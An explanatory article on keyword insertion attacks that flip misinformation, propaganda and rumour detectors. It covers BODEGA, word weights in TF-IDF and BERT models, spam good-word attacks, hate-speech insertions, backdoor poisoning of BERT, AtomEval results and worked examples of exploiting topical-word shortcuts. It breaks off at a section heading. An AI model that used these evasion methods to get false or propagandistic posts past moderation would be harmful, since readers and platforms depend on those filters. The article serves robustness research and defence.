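# Keyword insertion attacks on misinformation and propaganda detectors

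## How detectors of misinformation, propaganda and rumours classify text

A keyword insertion attack is an attempt to change the label a classifier gives a text by adding one or more words while leaving the original words in place. The classifiers targeted here are detectors, which label a text as misinformation, propaganda or rumour, or as none of these. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) note in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* that large platforms use detectors to screen posts for human moderators or to filter them automatically. Anyone whose posts are blocked has a motive to look for a version that passes, and adding a word is about the easiest edit to try.

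Suppose a news item about the fictional town of Harrowmere reads, "Harrowmere's tap water has been unsafe to drink since Monday, and the council is hiding the test results." The report is false. The council tested the water on Monday, found it within the legal limits and published the figures the next day. Whether a detector should flag the item, and on what grounds, depends on whether it is designed to detect misinformation, propaganda or rumours.

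### Four tasks under one name

BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built for testing attacks, separates four tasks that people often group together as misinformation detection. The tasks differ in their input and, more importantly, in who decided the correct labels.

Propaganda recognition classifies a text by how it is written, regardless of whether it is true. The input is a single sentence, averaging 24 words in BODEGA (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*). The labels come from SemEval-2020, a competition for language-processing systems, for which professional annotators marked the passages in news articles that use any of 14 techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. BODEGA counts a sentence as propaganda if a marked passage overlaps it. An annotator might well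 mark the second half of the Harrowmere item, and could do so even if the council really were withholding the results. Trained annotators disagree about such cases. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) gives the average agreement among the six annotators as 0.6, where 1 is perfect, so some of a detector's apparent errors on this corpus will be sentences on which the annotators disagreed.

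In fact-checking, the classifier receives a claim and some evidence, and its label describes the relation between them. The usual data set is FEVER, which pairs one-sentence claims with sentences from Wikipedia and labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information (BODEGA drops the third label). For example, the council's published figures refute the Harrowmere claim, but an article on the history of the town's reservoir neither supports nor refutes it. Predicting the verdict is one of four stages of a full fact-checking system described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). The system picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, predicts the verdict and writes a justification.

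In rumour detection, a rumour is information that spreads without a reliable source, and it may turn out to be true. If an anonymous account posted the Harrowmere item, the thread would count as a rumour whether or not its claim about the water was true. The input is a whole social media thread, about 320 words of original post and replies run together, so other users write much of the text that the detector classifies. BODEGA's threads concern six events, including the Boston marathon bombings and the Germanwings crash. People annotated a core of these threads by hand, and further threads were added automatically because their wording was similar, so some of the labels treated as correct do not come from a person's judgement of the thread itself.

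Hyperpartisan-news and fake-news classifiers take entire articles, which average about 709 words in BODEGA, and the label usually comes from the publisher's reputation. Journalists at BuzzFeed and at the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated outlets, and each article inherits its outlet's rating. ISOT, a widely used fake-news corpus, also labels articles by source. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, counts 21,417 "real" articles in it, all from the Reuters newswire, and 23,481 "fake" ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. If Reuters had carried the Harrowmere story by mistake, the corpus would list it as real. A detector trained on such labels can therefore learn to recognise publishers even though its users think it is judging whether stories are true.

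### From words to a score, and from a score to a verdict

Most detectors give each item a score between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the item belongs to the flagged class. They then compare the score with a threshold, commonly 0.5, to decide whether to flag the item. It is often easier to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.75 (odds of three to one) to log-odds of about 1.1.

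Word-count models are the simplest detectors, and in them one can follow every step. Verma's pipeline represents an article by its words and two-word phrases and ignores all other order. A term that occurs tf times gets the value 1 + ln(tf), so that repetition counts for less and less. The program multiplies this by a rarity factor, ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1, where N is the number of training articles and df the number that contain the term, and finally rescales all the values so that long and short articles are comparable. The whole scheme is called TF-IDF. Logistic regression, the classifier on top, has learned one weight w for each term, and

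log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where the x's are the rescaled values and b is a constant. "Council" has one weight, whether the council is hiding results or publishing them, except so far as a two-word phrase picks up the difference.

An added word contributes its own term to the log-odds, positive or negative. Because of the rescaling, it also shrinks every other term slightly, so even a word with a weight of zero moves the log-odds towards b. A word outside the model's vocabulary has no effect. Suppose the Harrowmere item starts at log-odds of 1.1 and an added word lowers this by 1.2. The score falls from 0.75 to about 0.48 and the verdict changes. The same reduction on an item that started at log-odds of 3.0 lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.86, and that item stays flagged. These numbers are made up, but for any detector with a score and a threshold, whether the verdict changes depends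 on how close the item was to the threshold as well as on the size of the reduction.

The operator of a detector chooses the score at which it flags text. Propasafe-Hybrid, a tool that Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, marks propaganda in news articles sentence by sentence. It treats sentences scoring below 0.50 as safe, highlights those between 0.50 and 0.75 in yellow and those above 0.75 in red. Its makers chose the lower cut-off to miss as little propaganda as possible, accepting that the tool would also flag some borderline sentences.

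### Encoders, prompted models and typed decisions

In a fine-tuned encoder, a word's effect on the classification depends on the words around it rather than on a fixed weight. The best-known encoder, BERT, is a neural network that Google trained on a large body of general text. It splits a text into words and word fragments and computes for each a list of numbers that depends on all the others. Fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples, with a small extra layer that outputs one number per class. The softmax formula converts these outputs into probabilities. An inserted word changes the numbers computed for every other word, so the same insertion can raise the probability of a class for one text and lower it for another. Developers fine-tune larger language models in much the same way, and BODEGA includes two sizes of Google's Gemma.

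A prompted large language model needs no labelled examples. The operator writes instructions, appends the item and reads the answer. Creanga and colleagues gave models from five companies whole news articles and asked for a list of the propaganda techniques in each, one per line. The output is text that a program has to parse, and it comes without a score unless the operator can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The model receives the instructions and the item as one continuous text.

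Zero-shot classifiers accept the names of the labels at the moment of use. The newest are typed decision models, which Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define as models that take an item and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options, and return a probability for every option and no free text. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first commercial product called a typed decision model, on 15 September 2026. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out that these models perform the same operation as the older method of scoring a fixed set of label strings under a prompt and taking the highest. A typed decision model does this in one pass, after training meant to make its probabilities calibrated, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 belong to the class. Tang and Zheng found mixed evidence of calibration. In one study of crash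 reports, Jev's probabilities implied that the features were present 4.8% of the time, while human coders found them 2.7% of the time. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so an insertion that moves the score by less than a hundredth may not change the output.

Real systems combine these parts. In Propasafe-Hybrid, a fine-tuned BERT scores every sentence, and only those at or above the threshold go on to GPT-5.2, which names the technique and explains it. This filter removes 80–87% of the sentences in a typical article. GPT-5.2 cannot clear a sentence that BERT has flagged and never receives the ones BERT has filtered out, so an attacker would only need to get a sentence past BERT, the older and smaller model, to hide it from the whole system. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), also describes detectors that retrieve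 documents before judging a claim, and agents that browse the web and call other tools.

### How accurate they are on unaltered text

The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of all items needing a flag that the detector flagged). Researchers can use BODEGA to compare detectors on the same four tasks. Its figures come from older models, including BiLSTM, a small neural network trained from scratch.

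| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in sentences | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Claims against evidence | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Rumours in threads | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The difference in performance between BERT and a far larger model is small. The task matters more, and later results are consistent with this. Kimmeth and colleagues cite an F1 of about 0.71 for the BERT model inside their tool. On the harder task of naming the techniques in a whole article, Creanga and colleagues reached 63.2 out of 100 with DeBERTa, a successor of BERT that they fine-tuned, and 63.6 with the best prompted model, Gemini Flash 2.5. When prompted only for a list, the five best prompted models wrongly reported more techniques than they missed, while most of the others did the opposite. When also prompted to explain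 its choices, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the techniques that were there, but only 37% of what it reported was correct.

Rumour detectors still perform unevenly across classes. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) used a BERT-based classifier which, on a set of COVID-19 rumours, had an F1 of 0.88 for false rumours, 0.64 for true ones and 0.62 for unverified ones.

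Article classifiers, by contrast, can score very high. In *Fake News Theories* (2026), a plain TF-IDF model reaches an F1 of 0.947. On ISOT, after removing duplicates and obvious giveaways, Verma got 0.981 from word counts and 0.999 from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. He then ran the same models on LIAR, a set of short political claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had rated. The models ranked false claims above true ones only slightly more often than chance (0.54 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5), and none did better than always giving the most common answer. The near-perfect ISOT score measures how well a model can tell Reuters articles from those of other sources.

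There is less evidence on typed decision models. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the original models from 24 published papers with Jev. With no training examples, Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets. Two of its clearest wins were on judging factuality, which is related to fact-checking, but none of the 24 papers deals with propaganda or rumours. Where Jev fell short, the most common cause was that the annotators followed a convention that the label's name does not convey. "Propaganda" seems to be such a label when it is shorthand for 14 particular techniques, so there is little reason to expect the factuality results to carry over to it.

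### What an attacker knows and how often they can try

An adversarial example is a text edited so that a detector classifies it differently, even though its meaning and correct label stay the same. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion describe an attack program that tried 26 rewrites of a propaganda sentence and selected one that changed the first word. The detector, a BiLSTM, had classified the original as propaganda with 95% confidence, but it classified the edited version as not propaganda with 55% confidence.

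How hard it is to find such a text depends on the attacker's access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes to the input would move the score most. In a black-box attack, they can only submit texts and see the output. BODEGA uses an intermediate, grey-box setting, in which the attacker sees both the score and the verdict and has the training data and a general description of the model, but not its weights. Someone with the training data can also build a substitute detector and practise on it as often as they like.

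Attackers cannot make unlimited attempts against a real system, and the number they are allowed is called the query budget. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion cite estimates that social networks accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user, and set their own limit at 50 attempts per text. The limit hinders attacks on long texts the most. In the original BODEGA tests, BERT-ATTACK, a program that swaps words one at a time, changed 90% of verdicts on news articles, using an average of 910 queries per article. When limited to 50 queries against a BERT detector, it changed none. Even in that test, the program had an advantage over an ordinary user because it could see the detector's score after every attempt, while a user learns only whether the post was published.

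## What counts as a keyword insertion attack

BERT-ATTACK looks for words to replace. In a keyword insertion attack, the attacker replaces nothing. An edit counts as one if it meets three conditions:

1. It only adds words, so anyone who deletes them has the original text again.
2. It is label-preserving, meaning that the correct label is the same before and after.
3. The detector labels the original correctly and the edited text incorrectly.

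Let x be the original text, x′ the edited text, y the correct label of a text and f the detector's verdict on it. In an attack, y(x′) = y(x) = f(x), but f(x′) ≠ y(x′). Przybyła and colleagues study adversarial examples that can involve any small edit but must keep the meaning, whereas a keyword insertion may add some meaning as long as the correct label stays the same.

A program can check whether an edit only adds words and whether the verdict changed, but judging whether the label is still correct requires someone who knows what the label stands for. In practice, the condition that the label stay correct causes most of the problems. A change of verdict in either direction counts. An attacker may want a detector to pass the false Harrowmere item or to flag the council's accurate notice that the water is fine.

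### Other ways of fooling a detector

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on fact-checkers by the size of the unit the attacker edits. Of the 38 attacks on claims in their survey, 22 manipulate characters or words and 16 generate whole sentences. Insertion attacks fall into both groups. Repeating a phrase is a word-level manipulation that only adds text, while Liu and colleagues classify embedding a trigger as sentence generation.

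It is more useful to distinguish insertions from other edits by whether the original words remain. If an attacker replaces "unsafe" with "dangerous" in the Harrowmere item, a synonym substitution, a word-count model no longer applies any weight it had learned for "unsafe". If the attacker misspells the word instead, it falls outside the model's vocabulary and contributes nothing. A paraphrase may remove nearly all the original wording. All three edits remove evidence that the detector was using. An insertion leaves that evidence in place, so the added word has to outweigh it or, in an encoder such as BERT, change the numbers that the model computes for the other words. A spell-checker can undo some misspellings but has nothing to correct in an insertion.

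A backdoor attacker works earlier, on the training data. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) added a short phrase praising a male actor to a small share of film reviews and relabelled those reviews "negative". When they altered 3% of the training reviews, many of the resulting models labelled every positive review that contained the phrase as negative. Even with 10% altered, accuracy on ordinary reviews typically fell by less than two or three points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed little. When 5% or more of the reviews were altered, BERT also responded to related words that Yavuz and Gursoy had not planted.

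A keyword insertion attacker has to find words that the model already responds to, unlike a backdoor attacker, who chooses a word and trains the model to respond to it. The edited texts can look identical, so seeing an added word change a verdict is not enough to identify the attack. That requires examining the training data or testing a model trained on clean data.

### Good words in spam

Spammers added words to get past filters well before researchers tried it on misinformation detectors. In a good word attack, the spammer adds words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek measured how well this worked in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005).

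Their two filters had learned from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which gives each word the weight

ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

and adds up the weights. A word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight and so lowers the total. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which is logistic regression under another name. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message stood exactly 1 above the threshold. Any set of words with weights adding up to −1 would then get half the blocked spam through.

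| How the attacker chose the words | Test messages sent to the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | none | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Frequent in ordinary English | none | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Frequent in English, rare in spam | none | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| First good words found by testing | about 3,000–4,000 | 59 | 20 |
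| Best words found by testing | about 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already padded their mail with such words and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) said the study showed that random or common words are ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. That is a fair account of those two methods, but an attacker who chose words by comparing ordinary English with a public archive of spam needed fewer than 300 words.

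To find words by testing, the attacker writes a message that the filter only just classifies as spam, then adds dictionary words one at a time and keeps those that get the message through. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on unaltered mail, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it because it had put heavier weights on single words.

The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Adding the words that were quickest to find had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. After retraining on spam that contained such words, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. But in this experiment the spammer kept using the same list of 1,000 words. Against a spammer who keeps looking for new words, the defence depends on retraining the filter faster than the spammer can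 search.

### Harmless words in hate speech

The correct label was hardly an issue in the spam research, because an advertisement is still an advertisement with a hundred respectable words added below it. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, explained why hate speech is similar. Adding hateful material to an ordinary comment makes it hate speech, but a hateful comment may stay just as hateful when harmless material is added. A classifier that adds up evidence for each side treats the two cases alike, which an attacker can exploit.

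The researchers appended between 10 and 50 words to every hateful text in the test data of seven detectors. The words came either from a list of common English words or from the non-hateful part of the detector's own training data, which the attacker would have to know or guess. With words from the training data, F1 on the hate class fell from 0.70 to 0.15 for a neural network that reads words in sequence, and from 0.75 to 0.47 for a logistic regression on short strings of characters. Only one detector's score hardly changed, falling from 0.50 to 0.45. It had a separate class for offensive but non-hateful tweets, which made up most of its training data, and ordinary words are not evidence of offensiveness. When the researchers added altered texts to the training data, most of the detectors recovered much of their performance, but the score of the one that had hardly changed fell to 0.30.

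The attack that gave the paper its title removes all the spaces from a hateful comment and appends a single affectionate word, so it is not a pure insertion. F1 fell to between 0 and 0.01 for the five word-based detectors, mainly because removing the spaces turned the whole comment into one unknown word. The result is therefore poor evidence of the effect of adding one word.

### When the added word changes the right answer

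Suppose someone inserts "not" into the Harrowmere item, so that the tap water "has not been unsafe to drink since Monday". The edit only adds a word, but it makes the claim about the water true, so a fact-checker might well stop flagging that claim and would be right to do so. The accusation against the council is still false, so the verdict on the whole item depends on how the task treats half-true items. Automated searches for triggers also find words that reverse a claim in this way.

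It is harder to judge whether adding "allegedly" is an attack. The council's test results refute the claim that the water is unsafe, but not the claim that somebody alleges it is. A strict fact-checker could therefore correctly change its verdict from "refuted" to "not enough information". However, readers may take the hedged sentence as much the same accusation, and a human fact-checker might rate it by the impression it gives. The correct label for a rumour detector does not change, because the thread is still spreading information without a reliable source. Adding the same word can therefore be an attack on a rumour detector but a legitimate edit for a fact-checker.

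BODEGA counts a sentence as propaganda if it contains even one marked passage, however short, so adding a word can easily change the correct label of a neutral sentence. For example, "The council published the test results on Tuesday" is neutral, but adding "disgraceful" before "test results" introduces loaded language, and a detector that then flags the sentence is applying the labelling rule correctly. Adding neutral words to a propaganda sentence usually does not change its label, because the marked passage is still there. But words that attribute the passage to someone else could persuade an annotator that the writer is only reporting it.

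Whether a changed verdict is an error can also depend on how broadly a detector's makers define its label. Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to the friendly sentence "You are great", and the "toxicity" score from Google's Perspective, a service for moderating comments, rose from 0.03 to 0.82. The new sentence is plainly not hate speech, but Perspective's definition of toxicity covers rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion, and some readers would put any swearing in that category.

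Hashtags raise the same issue for social media posts. A hashtag that names the town only adds a topical word. If a hashtag marks the post as satire, readers are not meant to believe the claim, and a misinformation detector that clears the post may be right. A campaign's hashtag could turn a complaint about water into an appeal to take sides, which matters for propaganda labels but doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

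Corpora labelled by publisher have the opposite problem, because an article counts as fake based on the outlet it came from and no added word can change that label. Even inserting "not" into every sentence would preserve it. The test then has to be whether people judge the story credible, since that is the judgement users want from the detector. It is sensible to have several people label the original and altered versions of each text without knowing the detector's verdict, and to count an attack as successful only if their label stays the same.

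### How people label altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether edits that researchers assume preserve a text's label really do so. They ran nine word-based attack programs on classifiers that label film and service reviews as positive or negative, and recruited 378 adults through advertisements and a paid survey platform. Each participant saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, none longer than 50 words. Participants labelled the sentiment of each text, rated its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later tried to pick out the changed words and compared altered texts with their originals.

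Participants gave the data set's label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The gap of about 17 points is a better estimate of the damage from the attacks than the full 28% disagreement on altered texts, because participants also disagreed with the data set on 11% of the originals. The gap varied widely between programs. For two of them, participants agreed with the original label on only 55.4% of the altered texts, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. For four others, the results were not statistically different from those for the originals. The number of words changed had no effect on whether participants agreed with the original label.

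The altered texts often looked odd as well. Participants judged 60.33% of them to be computer-altered, against 21.43% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of those words. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

Dyrmishi and colleagues studied word replacement and warn that people may perceive insertions differently. A word added to the end of a post leaves the original sentence intact, which should help preserve the label, but it may also be easier to spot. Their study cannot settle either point, and it used short reviews, which differ greatly from news.

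They argue that unnatural texts are not a relevant threat, because misinformation has to convince people after it has passed the detector. Liu and colleagues also require an effective attack to be fluent, so that a failure reveals faulty reasoning rather than sensitivity to noise. Gröndahl and colleagues assume an attacker who only needs readers to be able to recover the message with some effort. The definition used here does not require fluency. A strange word at the end of the Harrowmere item would be unlikely to stop residents from worrying about their water, and if the detector works automatically, nobody reads the post before it is published. Naturalness matters more when a human moderator checks what the detector passes, and researchers should report it separately.

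### How corrupted claims inflate success rates

Having people label thousands of edited texts is expensive, so researchers often use automatic measures of similarity. BODEGA's score, as Przybyła and colleagues describe it, multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the verdict changed, how similar the texts are in meaning according to a language model, and how similar they are character by character. The character measure does little to exclude a reversed claim, so the measure of meaning has to catch it. For example, inserting "not" and a space adds four characters to the 105 of the Harrowmere item, which gives a character similarity of about 0.96 if one divides by the longer length.

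In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this kind of filtering fails. They had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, rewrite each of 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways to get it past a fact-checker while keeping the same falsehood. The fact-checkers were versions of BERT and Gemma, and the evidence stayed fixed.

AtomEval breaks the original claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities and negation. A second model checks whether the rewrite still implies all of them. The test runs in one direction only, so a rewrite may add material as long as it keeps the original falsehood. The usual success rate counts every initially correct verdict that changes, while the validity-aware rate counts a change only if the rewrite also passes this test.

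| Rewriting method, generator and fact-checker | Verdict changed | Changed, and similar in meaning | Changed, and fluent | Changed, and claim preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit details, Mistral-7B, Gemma | 78.40% | 32.00% | 48.00% | 0.27% |
| Omit details, GPT-4.1, Gemma | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
| Make more complex, Mistral-7B, BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |
| Add a detail, Mistral-7B, Gemma | 41.87% | 29.60% | 40.80% | 6.67% |
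| Add a detail, GPT-4.1, Gemma | 2.93% | 2.93% | 2.40% | 2.93% |

The 78.40% figure represents 294 changed verdicts, and only one of those rewrites still contained the original claim. One false claim was that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. GPT-4.1, told to leave out details, wrote that it is a television series. The fact-checker correctly changed its verdict, but the usual measure counted this as a successful attack.

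Adding a detail is the method closest to keyword insertion. The generator had to keep the main claim and add one plausible detail that the evidence does not mention. GPT-4.1 did this, and every verdict it changed was a valid success, but it changed only 11 of the 375 verdicts on claims that Gemma had originally classified correctly, and 37 of 331 for BERT. Mistral-7B appeared far more effective, with 157 successes against Gemma, but 132 of them failed the check that the main claim was preserved.

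Insertions may still be harmful despite these low rates. The generators made one attempt per claim and got no feedback from the fact-checker, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages to find the best words. A generator may also reword the claim while adding to it.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether the changed verdicts had been mistakes. Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites that had changed the fact-checker's verdict but corrupted the claim, and had GPT-4.1 restore the missing or altered parts. All 40 then passed the preservation test, but only 9 still fooled the fact-checker. In most of the other cases, the fact-checker had probably been responding to a real change in the claim. The preservation test agreed with human judgements on 87.5% of 400 examples, but people rejected about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted, so even the lower success rates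 may be somewhat too high.

### Flip rate, score shift and control insertions

The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that an insertion makes wrong:

flip rate = (correct verdicts that become wrong) / (verdicts correct before the insertion)

If the insertion changes an item's correct label, the item stays in the denominator of the success rate but cannot count as a success. AtomEval treats corrupted claims the same way.

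The flip rate leaves out items the detector already had wrong, because an attacker cannot make them wrong again and a changed verdict on one of them may be a correction. Suppose a detector labels 150 of 200 items correctly, and an added word makes 30 of those verdicts wrong but corrects 20 of the other 50. The flip rate is 30 / 150, or 20%. Counting all changed verdicts would give 50 / 200, or 25%, and would count the corrections as successful attacks. Accuracy falls only from 75% to 70%, because the corrections offset 20 of the 30 new errors.

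Excluding the items a detector initially got wrong makes detectors harder to compare, because each may be tested on a different set. Of their 400 claims, Cen and colleagues tested Gemma on the 375 it initially got right and BERT on the 331 it got right. The weaker detector may be left with easier items, so it helps to also compare the two on the items both got right. The flip rate needs to appear beside the accuracy, because a detector that flags everything has a flip rate of zero but is useless. It is also useful to report separately how often flagged items pass and how often acceptable items become flagged.

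The score shift is the change in the detector's output caused by the insertion, as a probability or in log-odds:

score shift = log-odds after the insertion − log-odds before it

The change in score captures shifts that do not cross the threshold, can include items the detector already misclassified, and shows direction by its sign. Log-odds are usually the better scale. A word that lowers the log-odds by 1.2 reduces a probability of 0.75 by nearly three times as much as a probability of 0.95, although the change in log-odds is the same. The swear word inserted into "You are great" shifted Perspective's score by about 5 in log-odds.

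We can't tell from either number whether the particular word mattered. Any addition makes a text longer, and in a TF-IDF model even a word with zero weight moves the score. To measure this general effect, the tester makes a control insertion, adding a word unrelated to the label at the same place, and compares the results. If a topical word lowers the log-odds by 1.2 and a control word lowers them by 0.9, only 0.3 of the shift is specific to the topical word, and whether that difference is large enough to count is a statistical question. The control should be about as long and as common as the word under test. Several controls are better than one, because any single word may itself be associated with the label.

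Gröndahl and colleagues' two word lists allow a rough comparison of this kind. For the character-based logistic regression, words from the non-hateful training texts lowered F1 to 0.47, and common English words lowered it to 0.48. For the neural network that reads words in sequence, the same lists lowered F1 to 0.15 and 0.27. Knowing the training data therefore barely helped the attacker against the first detector but clearly helped against the second. Common words are an imperfect control, because they too may appear more often in harmless comments than in hateful ones. Random dictionary words can also be a misleading control, because both filters in Lowd and Meek's study had learned to treat these seemingly neutral words as signs of spam.

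## Topical words and the biases of training data

Misinformation and propaganda detectors learn to associate topical words with labels, much as Lowd and Meek's spam filters did with dictionary words. The name of a town or a footballer has no bearing on whether a story is true, but if it appears mostly in training articles with one label, the detector will treat it as evidence for that label. Such a name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Anyone who knows or guesses the shortcut can add the word to their own text.

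### How a neutral word gets its weight

When a data set labels each article by its publisher's rating, anything peculiar to the publisher predicts the label, including its home town and the officials its reporters usually phone. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give an example from September 2018, when the Daily Mail reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable, and outlets such as the BBC carried very similar stories on the same date. But Media Bias/Fact Check rates the Daily Mail low for factual reporting, so such a data set labels its article unreliable. Two nearly identical articles then have opposite labels, and a detector can tell them apart only by the habits of the two newsrooms.

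Rating articles one by one does not solve the problem if the two classes cover different subjects. FakeNewsNet, a large collection of fact-checked news, takes its labels partly from GossipCop, a website that checked stories about celebrities. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the headlines alone. Most of the words with the heaviest weights for "unreliable" were parts of celebrities' names, while those for "reliable" included "the" and "at". The model was about 78% accurate. A much larger BERT-based model that also received the full articles reached 81%, only three points more.

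The associations a detector learns for names also go out of date. A politician who appears mostly in true stories one year may appear mostly in false ones the next, but a detector trained on the first year's stories keeps the old association until someone retrains it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a word-count detector on 1,000 credible and 1,000 non-credible articles. The credible ones come from a regional newspaper, which prints the name of the county in 300 of them. The non-credible ones come from websites that do little local reporting, and only 60 contain the name. In a naive Bayes detector, like the first of Lowd and Meek's filters, the county's name gets the weight

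ln [ P(word | non-credible) / P(word | credible) ] = ln (0.06 / 0.30) = ln 0.2 = −1.61

Suppose the false Harrowmere item starts at log-odds of 1.10 for "non-credible", a probability of 0.75. Adding the county's name after the town's lowers the log-odds to −0.51 and the probability to 0.38, though the claim about the water is still false. With a threshold of 0.5, the item now passes.

A topical word can also get an accurate text flagged. Suppose a propaganda detector has learned from 1,000 articles by propaganda outlets and 1,000 by reliable ones, and the name of a water-treatment chemical appears in 200 of the propaganda articles and 50 of the reliable ones. The name's weight is ln (0.20 / 0.05) = ln 4 = +1.39. The council's honest notice about the water starts at a probability of 0.31, or log-odds of −0.80. If the council adds the name of the chemical it tested for, the log-odds rise to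 0.59 and the probability to 0.64, and the detector flags the notice as propaganda. This happens without any attack, because the council mentioned a subject that propaganda outlets write about more often.

The example ignores absent words, which some versions of naive Bayes also count. In such a detector, the absence of the county's name adds ln (0.94 / 0.70) = 0.29 to the item's log-odds. Inserting the name removes that as well, so the total shift is −1.90. Naive Bayes also treats words as independent. If the newspaper nearly always prints the county's name together with the county town's, an attacker who adds both names gets the full weight of each, so what is really one piece of evidence counts twice. Logistic regression learns all its weights together and would divide the weight between the two names.

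An encoder such as BERT combines all the words through many layers of non-linear calculation before it computes the log-odds, so the county's name has no fixed weight like −1.61. The name might shift the score of a post with no other place names but not the score of a post already full of them. The association may also spread to words that the developer never counted. Yavuz and Gursoy's backdoored BERT models responded to words related to the planted phrase, and a detector that associates one county with credible news might well treat a neighbouring county similarly.

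### What happened when researchers added typical words

A skewed word count shows that a detector could have learned a shortcut. Testing whether it did requires adding the word and comparing the outputs. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* with topic and review classifiers, but not with misinformation detectors.

Their main target was a neural network that processes text character by character and sorts encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. To find words to insert, they calculated which characters in each training text most influenced the model's error, joined these characters into words and phrases, and counted which phrases came up most often in each class. The most frequent one for buildings was "historic". Adding that one word to a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the model's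 classification from company, with 99.7% confidence, to building, with 88.6% confidence.

Another of their models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted "boring", an opinion word, into a favourable review, but in a phrase about the previous summer rather than the film. The model's prediction changed from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative.

An attacker could find most of these phrases without access to the model's internals. Liang and colleagues also replaced each word of a text with spaces in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. About 80% of the typical phrases they found matched those from the internal calculation, though they still needed the training texts and the confidence scores. Automated searches for triggers, by contrast, can find words that are not typical of any class.

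Their results do not give a flip rate. They report 26 altered descriptions that ended up in a class they chose, but they edited each by hand for about 15 minutes and also misspelled or removed words where that helped. Only 6 of the 26 used insertions alone. They also made no control insertions.

Many of their insertions would also be unsuitable for news. To make several typical phrases read naturally, they often placed the phrases in an invented statement, such as a claim that a light aircraft had appeared in an American romantic film. The description is still about an aircraft, so its correct class stays the same. But an invented fact in a news report is itself misinformation, so adding one to a true story would change the correct label. The county's name in the Harrowmere item avoids this problem because it is accurate.

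Readers rarely noticed the changes. Liang and colleagues gave 23 students 20 texts each, half altered. The students classified the altered texts about as accurately as the originals (94.8% against 94.2%) and located only 12 of 594 changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants found a far larger share when they knew how many words to look for.

In one of the 26 cases, three edits had a much larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. The model had classified a description of some old roads in Boston as a building with 83.7% confidence. Removing a word lowered this by 27.3 percentage points, adding an invented sentence by 17.5, and altering a character by 10.1. None of these edits changed the verdict alone. If their shifts in log-odds had added up, the confidence in "building" would have been about 21% after all three. Instead, the model classified the altered text as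 a means of transport with 95.7% confidence, which leaves at most 4.3% for "building". A tester who tries words one at a time may therefore underestimate what several can do together.

### Give-away phrases in fact-checking

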